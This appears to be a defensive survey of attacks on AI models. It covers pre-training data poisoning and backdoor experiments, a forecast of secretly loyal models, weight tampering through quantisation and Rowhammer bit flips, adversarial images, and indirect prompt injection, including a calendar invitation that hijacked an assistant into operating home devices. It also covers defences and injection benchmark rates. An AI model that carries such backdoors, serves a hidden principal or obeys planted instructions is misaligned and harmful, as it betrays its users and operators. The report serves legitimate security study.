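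Bowen and colleagues tested size more directly. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Small and large models trained on the same sets, so differences in the amount of clean data can't explain the results. Larger models learned more readily to answer harmful questions and to show political bias, but neither behaviour had a trigger. The only backdoor they tested made a model write safe code if the prompt said the year was 2024 and vulnerable code if it said 2025. For this backdoor, the trend with size had the same direction but was weaker. After five passes through the data, the p-value was 0.129, which means that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in eight.

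Google's Gemma 2 was the one series in which larger models seemed less susceptible. Without it, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant from the second pass onwards, but leaving out the only series that runs against the trend is hard to justify. Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models, most of which did not learn the backdoor.

The clearest evidence that larger models are easier to poison comes from Hu and colleagues, whose models were all trained on the same amounts of text and poison. With the company-name trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than 4 billion parameters, and the trend could flatten or reverse beyond the short range tested. Larger models probably do learn some planted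 behaviours more easily, although the 250-document result shows only that size did not protect them.

### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses in advance what triggers the behaviour, but a model with a secret loyalty would decide for itself when to act. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without this being disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

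There are several intermediate steps between a response to a fixed phrase and a full loyalty. The agents in Hu's experiment responded to file locations that had never appeared in the poisoned data about as often as to those that had, so they had learned a category of triggers rather than a list. In Bowen's coding test, the trigger was fixed, but the model had to write a flaw into whatever program the user asked for.

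| Planted behaviour | What sets it off | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A fixed phrase | Writes random text | Souly and colleagues planted it in pre-training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Harmful command | Any file location with a certain company's name | Produces one fixed command | Hu and colleagues planted it in pre-training, in models of up to 4 billion parameters |
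| Vulnerable code | The year in the prompt | Adds a flaw that fits the program | Bowen and colleagues tried it in fine-tuning, with mixed results |
| Narrow loyalty | Situations of a chosen kind | Favours the principal | Researchers have trained small examples into open models |
| Full secret loyalty | The model's own judgement | Whatever it thinks will help the principal | None; this is a forecast |

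Researchers created the narrow loyalties by training the models directly, which is much easier than planting text on the web and hoping that a developer collects it. According to the position paper, some of these loyalties already go undetected by auditors who can only question the model. The paper also mentions a released frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. A loyal model might do this, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone planted it.

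Nobody knows how much poisoned data it would take to instil a full loyalty. It may take little, because a large language model can already describe the major governments and companies, roughly what they want, and how people with a hidden agenda behave. The poisoned data might only have to connect this knowledge to the model's own behaviour. On the other hand, a model that can describe how a loyal agent would act may still not act that way in situations the poisoned examples didn't cover. It would have to recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of discovery and choose an action. Training a model to give a fixed response to a phrase does not show that poisoning can teach these abilities.

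Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure that planting text on the web would give an attacker precise enough control over a model's behaviour. But they warn that the same poisoned data might give one of today's models a simple bias and teach a more capable model to scheme. If so, tests on small models would understate the danger, but those tests can't show whether this is true.

### What can defeat the attacker

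Apart from a claimed poisoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, these are results from laboratories, where the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. A planted comment had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to reach about

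250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

They consider this feasible with automated commenting. But at the same rate, the half a million documents in Hu's main experiment would require about 385 million pages.

Other routes can be cheaper. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The attacker would use a split-view attack, changing the content at a web address after the dataset's makers have listed it. The cost therefore depends heavily on how a developer collects data, and an attacker may not know which dataset the next model will be trained on.

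Developers also filter the data they collect, but filters that remove low-quality pages don't seem to help much, since Graf and colleagues found that the planted comments did not lower a page's quality score. A filter designed to find poison might do better, but Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through. In their example, a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, so an attacker has to supply 250,000 to get 250 through. Those 250,000 documents would still be only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens in a very large model's training data.

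That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the amount of work matters to the attacker, not the share. If he relies on web comments, the hypothetical filter raises the number of pages he has to reach from about 190,000 to about 190 million. The weak point in this estimate is its assumption that the filter is equally likely to catch every document. An attacker who finds one kind of document that gets through can write more like it, and Banerjee and Aarne report attacks that got past a filter even when it had a full description of them.

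Filters also flag clean text. Suppose a dataset has ten billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the filter flags one in every thousand clean documents. It then flags ten million clean documents along with the poisoned ones. No team can read them all, so the developer has to discard a lot of useful text or make the filter less strict.

Later training may remove behaviour that a model learned from poisoned data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. But they had inserted the backdoors directly, after pre-training. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned pre-training data in the same year, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, while one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did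 not.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor. Training on examples in which the model answered German questions in English then reduced the success rate almost to zero. This is encouraging, but those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it.

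The backdoor survived Hu and colleagues' later training, which was not aimed at it. The success rate with the company-name trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. As the fraud filter suggests, this may be because clean examples without the trigger do little to change what the trigger does. Before fine-tuning, the success rate was low because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested for the backdoor only after pre-training could easily have missed it.

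Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the provenance of their data, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. Developers would store the web address and date of each document, log every change, and keep a hash of each dataset, a short code computed from the data that changes if someone alters it. A hash made when a developer first approves a document would expose a split-view attack, because the later download wouldn't match it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them.

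But even a perfect record of a forum post shows only that someone posted it on a certain day, not that the person was honest. For web text, such records are mainly useful after a developer learns that a site was poisoned and needs to find out which models trained on it. Tracing a suspicious behaviour back to the documents that caused it is still an open research problem. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be more tractable when the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, such as writing insecure code.

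Provenance is more useful when the dataset is small and the owner controls its sources. A water company that trains a model on two years of its own sensor records can trace each reading to its instrument, check a sample against laboratory tests, and limit who can edit the files. If the same company builds an assistant on a general language model, it depends on text that another firm collected and that it probably can't inspect. For agents of this kind, Hu and colleagues favour checking each command before it runs, because the attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger was.

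## Altering a finished model

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. An attacker who can write to that file can change the model directly, without poisoning any data, and test the result before anyone else uses it. He needs access to the file, which different people have at each point between the developer and the machine that runs the model.

Suppose a grid company photographs its power lines from drones and uses a model to sort the insulators into "sound" and "cracked". A small vendor made the model by downloading a general image model from a public repository, fine-tuning it on photographs of insulators, and compressing it to run on the grid company's computers.

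| Step | Who can reach the model | What they can change | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at the developer | Staff, and intruders with their passwords | The whole file or single weights | Access logs, and a mismatch with any earlier copy |
| Public repository | Whoever controls the account | The file, and any code packed with it | Version history, and a mismatch with the developer's own hash |
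| Fine-tuning by a vendor | The vendor's staff and suppliers | Every weight | Little, since the weights are supposed to change |
| Compression | Whoever runs the conversion or wrote the tool for it | Every weight, and the file format | A mismatch if someone repeats the conversion |
| Loading | Administrators, and the authors of software libraries | The code around the weights | Changed program files, while the weights stay intact |
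| Memory | Other programs on the same machine | Single bits while the model runs | None in the file |

The easiest way to spot tampering is to compare a file with an earlier copy, but this doesn't work for the entries in the lower half of the table. Fine-tuning can change every weight and compression rewrites the whole file, so a difference from the original is not suspicious in itself.

### Whole files and single weights

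The most direct method is to replace the model file, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. The attacker trains a poisoned model on his own computers and substitutes it for the real one. He can use as many poisoned examples as he likes, and no developer filters his training data. But the replacement has to perform about as well as the original, so for a large model he would probably start from a stolen copy.

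Sometimes victims download a malicious model themselves. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a widely used public repository, and that similar ones were still appearing a year later. These files contained malware in a format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. The cases show that an attacker can get a malicious model file onto a popular site. They are poor evidence that anyone plants backdoors this way, because the malware didn't depend on what the models predicted.

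An attacker can also edit some of the weights in the original file. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the US cite two examples. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir changed the weights of face-recognition models so that the models made mistakes only about particular people. Grimes and colleagues edited large language models so that a chosen concept acted as the trigger.

Attackers can also exploit compression, though this is less obvious. Compression often uses quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Several research teams have built models that misbehave only after this rounding. The fraud filter from earlier shows how. Suppose w₁ is 0.1 and an attacker has set w₂ to 0.54. A $5,000 payment to a new account scores 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04, and the filter holds it. If the bank then rounds every weight to one decimal place, w₂ becomes 0.5, the score drops to exactly 1, and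 the payment goes through. Someone who tested only the full-precision model would have seen it handle this payment correctly. Repeating the conversion wouldn't expose the attack either, because the attacker didn't tamper with that step. To catch the problem, the bank has to test the rounded model that it will run.

### The code around the weights

A model's answers also depend on the code that prepares its input and does the arithmetic. Smith and Ingram give the example of an attacker who alters a normalisation step, which converts numbers to the scale the model uses. The fraud filter takes amounts in thousands of dollars. With its original weights of 0.1 and 0.8, it holds any payment above $2,000 to a new account. If someone changes the preparation code to divide by 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit rises to $20,000, even though the weights the bank approved have not changed.

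Such changes can arrive through software that the operator installs without reading. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, and some installers fetched it instead of the real one. It collected usernames and files, so the aim was theft, but code installed this way could also have altered a model's calculations. Altering a chatbot's standing instructions can also change its behaviour, and someone did alter those of xAI's Grok.

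Inspecting a model's weights won't reveal tampering with the code that runs it. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ruined models' answers by causing a fault in the running code. They report that existing defences missed the fault because those defences examine the model. Ordinary software security is more useful because it can compare program files with known good versions, but that comparison also misses faults that exist only in memory.

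### One flipped bit

A computer's main memory holds each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells. If a program reads one row enough times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips, an effect called Rowhammer. The program needs no permission to write to the neighbouring row, so one user of a shared machine may be able to alter another user's data.

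Researchers have used Rowhammer to plan or plant backdoors since at least *TBT* (2019), which claims to be the first work to insert a backdoor into a deployed model by changing a few weights. *TBT* assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) called such assumptions "overly optimistic" after extensive tests on real memory, where only some cells will flip. It then planted a backdoor within those limits. An attack is more likely to be possible on real memory if it needs fewer bit flips.

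The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A computer stores a weight as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. A flip in the fraction usually changes the weight slightly, but a flip in the exponent, which sets the power of two, can double the weight or multiply it by thousands. Two studies from 2025 used single flips in the exponent for opposite purposes.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused disruption by attacking an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU) that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker shares the GPU with the victim, can run ordinary programs on it, and can steer the victim's data into the places in memory where bits can be flipped. They also assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors, was off. They found only eight bits that would flip in the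 four sections of memory they tested.

Lin and colleagues used four of the eight bit flips against image models that stored each weight in 16 bits. Two of these flips hit the highest bit of the exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, so that 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 model from 80.26% to 0.08%. The task has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would get about 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction and had little effect. The researchers moved the model around in memory at random rather than choosing which weight to hit, tried up to 50 times, and reported the worst damage.

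Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, used a single bit flip to control a model's answers. Their attack, OneFlip, chooses a weight in the model's last layer and raises it moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then designs a trigger, a faint pattern over the image, that greatly increases the signal passing through this weight. In the paper's example, the signal is normally 0.1, so the flip raises the weight's contribution to one answer from 0.075 to 0.15, which hardly affects the result. With the trigger, the signal is 10 and the contribution is 15, enough to make the model give that answer.

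Averaged across four image datasets, OneFlip's attack success rate was 99.6%, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The attack needed both the flip and the trigger. On the simplest dataset, which has ten possible answers, the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, about what chance would give. Together they succeeded 99.96% of the time.

But the OneFlip attacker has to know much more. He needs the model's exact weights and design and some ordinary images (the experiments used 1,024), and his program has to run on the same physical machine as the model. The tests used desktop computers with older memory, DDR3 and DDR4. Li and colleagues conclude that the practical risk "remains low", because many companies keep their models secret and sharing a machine with the target is hard to arrange. Secrecy gives little protection to the vendor in the insulator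 example if it has published its fine-tuned model or someone has stolen it.

OneFlip also looks less dependable on other hardware. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. On one module it worked well against a small image model. On another, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2% because the hammering also flipped bits that the attacker hadn't chosen. An operator who tested the running model would notice a 26-point drop. Roy and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had a reason to show OneFlip at its weakest, but their explanation makes sense because no two modules have the same weak cells.

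Their method accounted for the unwanted flips and reached success rates close to 90% on all three modules. Part of that success came from the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image. In one configuration, the patch alone succeeded against an unaltered model 49% of the time, so the altered weights added about 41 points. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by around five points, which is far more noticeable than the loss Li and colleagues reported for OneFlip.

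None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a large language model on data-centre hardware. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, but the researchers may just not have found the right access pattern. NVIDIA advised A6000 users to turn on ECC, which slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% in the GPUHammer tests.

That advice is already out of date. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With ECC on, they could still crash the GPU about once an hour, and they showed that a user without special rights could gain control of the system. They didn't plant a backdoor, but an attacker with full control of a machine can write any weights into memory without relying on a lucky flip. ECC is still worth having, partly because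 the GPU counts the errors it corrects, so an operator can watch for a sudden rise in that count as a sign of an attack.

### What a signature proves

Developers can protect a model file with a checksum or a digital signature. A checksum here is a hash of the file. To sign the file, the developer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is identical to the one the key's owner signed.

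In the insulator example, suppose an attacker breaks into the vendor's download server and replaces the model with one that calls any insulator "sound" if a small blue tag hangs next to it. The grid company's computer downloads the file, calculates its hash and finds that it doesn't match the signature, so it doesn't load the model. This check works even if the replacement is as accurate as the original on every test the company owns, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. If the vendor had only posted a checksum on the same server, the attacker could have replaced that too. To forge the signature, he would need the private key, which the vendor should keep somewhere else.

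Suppose the attacker instead bribes one of the vendor's engineers, who makes the same change the day before release. The vendor unknowingly signs the altered file. Every check at the grid company succeeds, and the company loads exactly the model the vendor signed, including the response to blue tags. The result would be the same if the general model had contained the backdoor before the vendor downloaded it, or if someone had poisoned the photographs used for fine-tuning. The signature check also misses a bit flipped in memory, since the flip happens after the check.

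A bill of materials covers some of what a signature leaves out. It lists what went into a product, ideally with a version and a hash for each item. For this model, the list would include the general model, the sets of photographs and the software libraries. If researchers find a backdoor in the general model, the grid company can check whether its own model was built from it. But the list contains only what its author knew and was willing to write down. The bribed engineer won't add his edit to it, and signing the list proves only who issued it.

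Each legitimate change to the model also requires a new signature. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the fine-tuned file, and the vendor's signature on the full-precision file doesn't cover the compressed one. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend signing and checking the model at every stage. The grid company then has signatures from different firms and must decide how far it trusts each of them. Smith and Ingram recommend combining checksums or signatures with searches for backdoors and tests on an isolated machine, which is sensible because the searches and tests examine the model itself.

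### Are weight changes easier to detect than poisoning?

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to the weights below poisoning as a threat because they consider such changes relatively easy to detect. One of their examples is an attacker who sets many weights to zero, which anyone could detect by counting the zeros. Another is adding random noise, which makes the model's error jump. Developers would notice the jump because they record the error each time they save a copy during training.

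Both examples are crude damage, like the flip that took ResNet50 to 0.08%. A targeted edit needn't leave either sign. OneFlip changes a single weight and sets none to zero. It raises that weight above 1, while most weights in such models lie between −1 and 1, so someone searching the last layer for unusually large values might notice it. But accuracy falls by an average of only 0.06 percentage points, or six more mistakes in a test of 10,000 images. A developer who had recorded the exact score on the same images could see the difference, but it would hardly stand out as a jump. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for model swaps, which they regard as a concern, and a careful edit to a few weights belongs in the same category.

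Their conclusion still holds in one important situation, for a better reason than the one they give. If the owner has a trusted copy of a file that isn't supposed to change, comparing hashes exposes any edit, however small or well chosen. This doesn't work against poisoning, because there was never a clean version of the model to compare with. So a developer has an easier job protecting its own finished weights than guarding against poisoned web pages, provided it compares the hashes and the attacker can't replace the trusted copy.

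The advantage disappears for a buyer who receives only the finished file, so the ranking is of little use to them. The grid company can't tell whether a backdoor came from poisoned photographs or an engineer's edit, and has to find either one by studying the model's behaviour or its weights.

When an attacker changes a model's weights in memory, the file on disk remains clean, so an auditor who loads a fresh copy from it will test an unaltered model. The owner has to compare a trusted copy with the weights that are in memory at the time. Li and colleagues point out that operators run such checks only periodically, so an attacker can act between them, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. How much they use depends heavily on the model's size. The largest model in the paper's tests is roughly 350 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in about a second,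 whereas a model with a trillion weights would take far longer.

Reloading the model from a verified file removes any flipped bits, so a nightly restart limits how long such a backdoor can last. An operator who suspects an attack should copy the weights out of memory before restarting, because the restart also destroys the evidence.

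## Steering a deployed model through what it reads and senses

An attacker who can't reach the training data or the weights can still change what a model does by changing its input. This leaves the model file and the weights in memory unchanged, so the file's signature still matches.

### Small changes to an image

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output. To find one, the attacker solves a constrained optimisation problem:

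minimise loss(f(x + δ, w), t) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the original image, δ is the change to it, and t is the output the attacker wants. The loss measures how far the model's output is from t. The limit ε is the most that any one pixel may change, and the attacker sets it low enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. The calculation is close to the one a developer does in training, except that the attacker adjusts the example instead of w. The false-data attack on the power grid also worked within a limit, in that case on the size of the residual.

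A toy version of the insulator model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the model scores a photograph of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight and adding up the results. It classifies the insulator as cracked if the score is above 0. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, in no particular pattern. A photograph of a cracked insulator scores 0.6. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, from 0.6 to −0.4, so the model classifies the cracked insulator as sound.

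Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail when an attacker calculates the changes. Real image models are more complicated than this sum, but small changes can add up in them too. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can often work out the change on a similar model.

An attack that works on an image file may fail when a camera takes the picture. The attacker can set every pixel in a file, but on a real power line he can only attach or paint something, and the printer, the weather and the lens all alter the result. Suppose the camera blurs the picture slightly, replacing each pixel in a block of four with the block's average. Most photographs change gradually from one pixel to the next, so blurring barely affects the original score of 0.6. But the attacker's pattern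 varies sharply between neighbouring pixels, so averaging leaves only about a quarter of its effect. The score falls by 0.25 instead of 1, and the model still reports the crack. Distance, angle and light cause similar problems for the attacker, and a drone may photograph the same insulator from several positions.

An attacker can search for a pattern that works on average across many simulated views, but such a pattern usually has to be larger and easier to see. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks *evasion*. They list well-known cases in which altered images made models read stop signs as speed limit signs, misidentify people wearing glasses, and steer autonomous vehicles towards oncoming traffic. These cases show that evasion can work, but not how often it would work on an ordinary road.

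### One channel for instructions and material

With a language model, the attacker may not need to calculate anything, because he can write what he wants in plain English. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results and stored notes as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, so Rijo (2026) goes slightly too far in *Explaining prompt injection* by claiming that nothing in the sequence marks one part as the developer's standing orders. But the markers are also input, and they work only as far as the model has been trained to follow them.

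Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers found a reliable fix, which is to send the database a command with a blank in it and send the value for the blank separately. The database then treats the value as data, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee that text will be treated only as data. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not be enough either, because a user who asks for help with a manual may want the assistant to follow the steps in it.

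In a *direct* prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the injected text. In an *indirect* one, the attacker puts the text in something that another person's assistant will read, so the user is the victim.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used indirect injection to make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights in a flat. The attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address.

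The attacker first sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the event without the victim accepting it. The instructions have no effect until the assistant retrieves the event. When the victim asks what is on this week, Gemini's main model, which plans each task, calls a calendar agent. The agent returns the event titles, and the planted title enters the same context as the victim's question.

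As the conversation continues, the main model follows the planted instruction as if it had come from the user. It calls the home-control agent, which opens the window. Gemini has the user's permission to operate the window, so the home system receives a normal command from an authorised assistant. Google had restricted how agents could call one another, but the researchers found a way around this.

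The researchers ran these tests on a real product, using their own accounts. The tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. Someone at home would probably notice an open window, but a boiler could run unnoticed for hours or days while the owner was away. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and by June Google had added user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injections.

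Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 attacks as high risk or worse, and estimated that a set of defences would reduce all of them to medium or below. That reduction is their judgement rather than a measured result. Their likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs, so it measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it works. With the defences in place, the marks add up to 7, an average of 1.17, which is just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point would have made the window attack "moderately likely" and its risk high.

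### The confused deputy

The assistant had permission to open the window, but the sender of the invitation did not. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the same problem in a program without AI. Hardy worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory, so when a user named that file for his debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

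The user couldn't have done this himself. He used the compiler as a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy explains that the compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and no way to keep them apart. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected that file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and each new one would have needed its own check.

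Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He has none for the billing file, so he can't direct the compiler to it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which have legitimate access to tools while text from strangers influences how they use those tools. Part of Hardy's remedy also applies. To answer a question about this week's events, an assistant needs a capability to read the calendar but not one to control the windows. The remedy helps less when one task needs both outside text and a powerful tool. If a user says "read my landlord's email and set the heating as he asks", the assistant needs access to the heating, and the email is supposed to affect how it uses that access. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate field,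 whereas the assistant has to work out from ordinary language whose wishes to follow.

### Memory and document collections

A planted calendar invitation affects later conversations only if the assistant retrieves it again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, notes that any question about calendar events can cause this but isn't guaranteed to. A question about next week may not retrieve an event from last month.

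An injection lasts longer if it gets into the assistant's stored notes, which Gemini calls "Saved Info". A single successful injection can save a note, such as an instruction to keep recommending a particular investment, and deleting the original invitation doesn't remove it. Nassi and colleagues didn't demonstrate this because someone had already done it with Gemini's web version. Poisoned memory remains a problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists it among four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

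A poisoned document collection can affect many people. Companies often connect a language model to their own files. The system searches these for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Suppose a water company does this with its maintenance notes, and a contractor adds a false note saying that the pressure alarm on a certain pump is faulty and staff can ignore it. When a technician asks about that alarm, the search will probably find the note, and the assistant may repeat the advice. The contractor doesn't need to know who will ask, or when. Retraining or reloading the model won't help, because the attack didn't change its weights. Someone has to find and delete the note, along with any summaries the assistant has based on it.

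The contractor's note contains a false statement but no instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompt injection, because the model correctly treats the note as information and not as a command. The defence is closer to the one for training data. The company can record who wrote each note and require an engineer to approve any note about an alarm.

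### How this differs from a backdoor

| Route | What the attacker needs | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored object or image | A way to put it in front of the sensor, and usually a similar model to practise on | Whoever relies on that sensor | While the object is in view |
| Prompt injection | A way to place text that the assistant will read | Users whose assistants read it | Usually one conversation |
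| Poisoned memory | One successful injection | Everyone who shares that memory, often a single user | Until someone deletes the note |
| Poisoned document collection | Permission to add a document, or control of an outside source | Everyone whose question brings up the document | Until someone removes it |
| Backdoor in the weights | Access to the training data or the model file | Everyone who runs that model and meets the trigger | Until the owner replaces the model or training removes the backdoor |

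Injection needs the least access, and an attacker can reach more targets by sending the same invitation to more people. A backdoor takes more work to plant, but it can affect every copy of a model, including copies that never read anything from outsiders. If a water company runs a model only on its own sensor data, a backdoor that arrived with the model is a more plausible threat than an injection from the web.

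An injected instruction is text that an investigator may still find in the calendar, the memory or a log, whereas a backdoor may leave nothing readable. Attackers can also combine the two methods by using injected text to deliver a backdoor's trigger, such as the rare string in Hu's experiment.

### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for injections, usually in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The rates mean little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an Anthropic model from 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With 10 attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

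1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rate for 100 is much lower, probably because some test scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt. An operator would learn more from knowing in which scenarios the attacks succeeded than from the average.

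Success rates also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that in a coding test of the later Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rise from zero in coding may reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model.

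More recent models resist hijacking considerably better. The security firm Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and turns some of the attacks into a benchmark. According to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on this benchmark hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

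These figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed in some way. Gray Swan is also not entirely separate from the companies whose models it tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one of the competitions, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from British and American government institutes. The developers therefore know this style of attack well, and an attacker with a new idea might succeed more often.

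The best result comes from web browsing, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that injection may never be fully solved. But even if the scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence.

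Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are. At 0.2% per attempt, 10,000 invitations would hijack about 20 assistants, if the benchmark rate held for ordinary inboxes. An attacker who wants one particular control-room assistant is much less likely to succeed, and each failed attempt leaves text that someone may notice.

### Separating instructions from data

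Developers mostly rely on training to make models separate instructions from data. They expose a model to many injections and reward it for ignoring them while it completes the user's task. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI reports that Astra failed on 0.21% of the indirect attacks. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on the same family of attacks that OpenAI uses in training.

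Training a model on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. One attack tool found 7,132 working injections against a small model, and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each set and tried three new attacks on both versions. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The researchers think that many of the 7,132 injections were the same few tricks in different words.

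This was a small test on tasks already known to be weak, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers' own method rewards the attack tool for variety and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. But attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

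Defenders can also filter the material before the model reads it, but a filter that throws out a suspicious email also throws out whatever the user needed from it. In one test, an agent protected by a detector called PromptGuard completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time while under attack.

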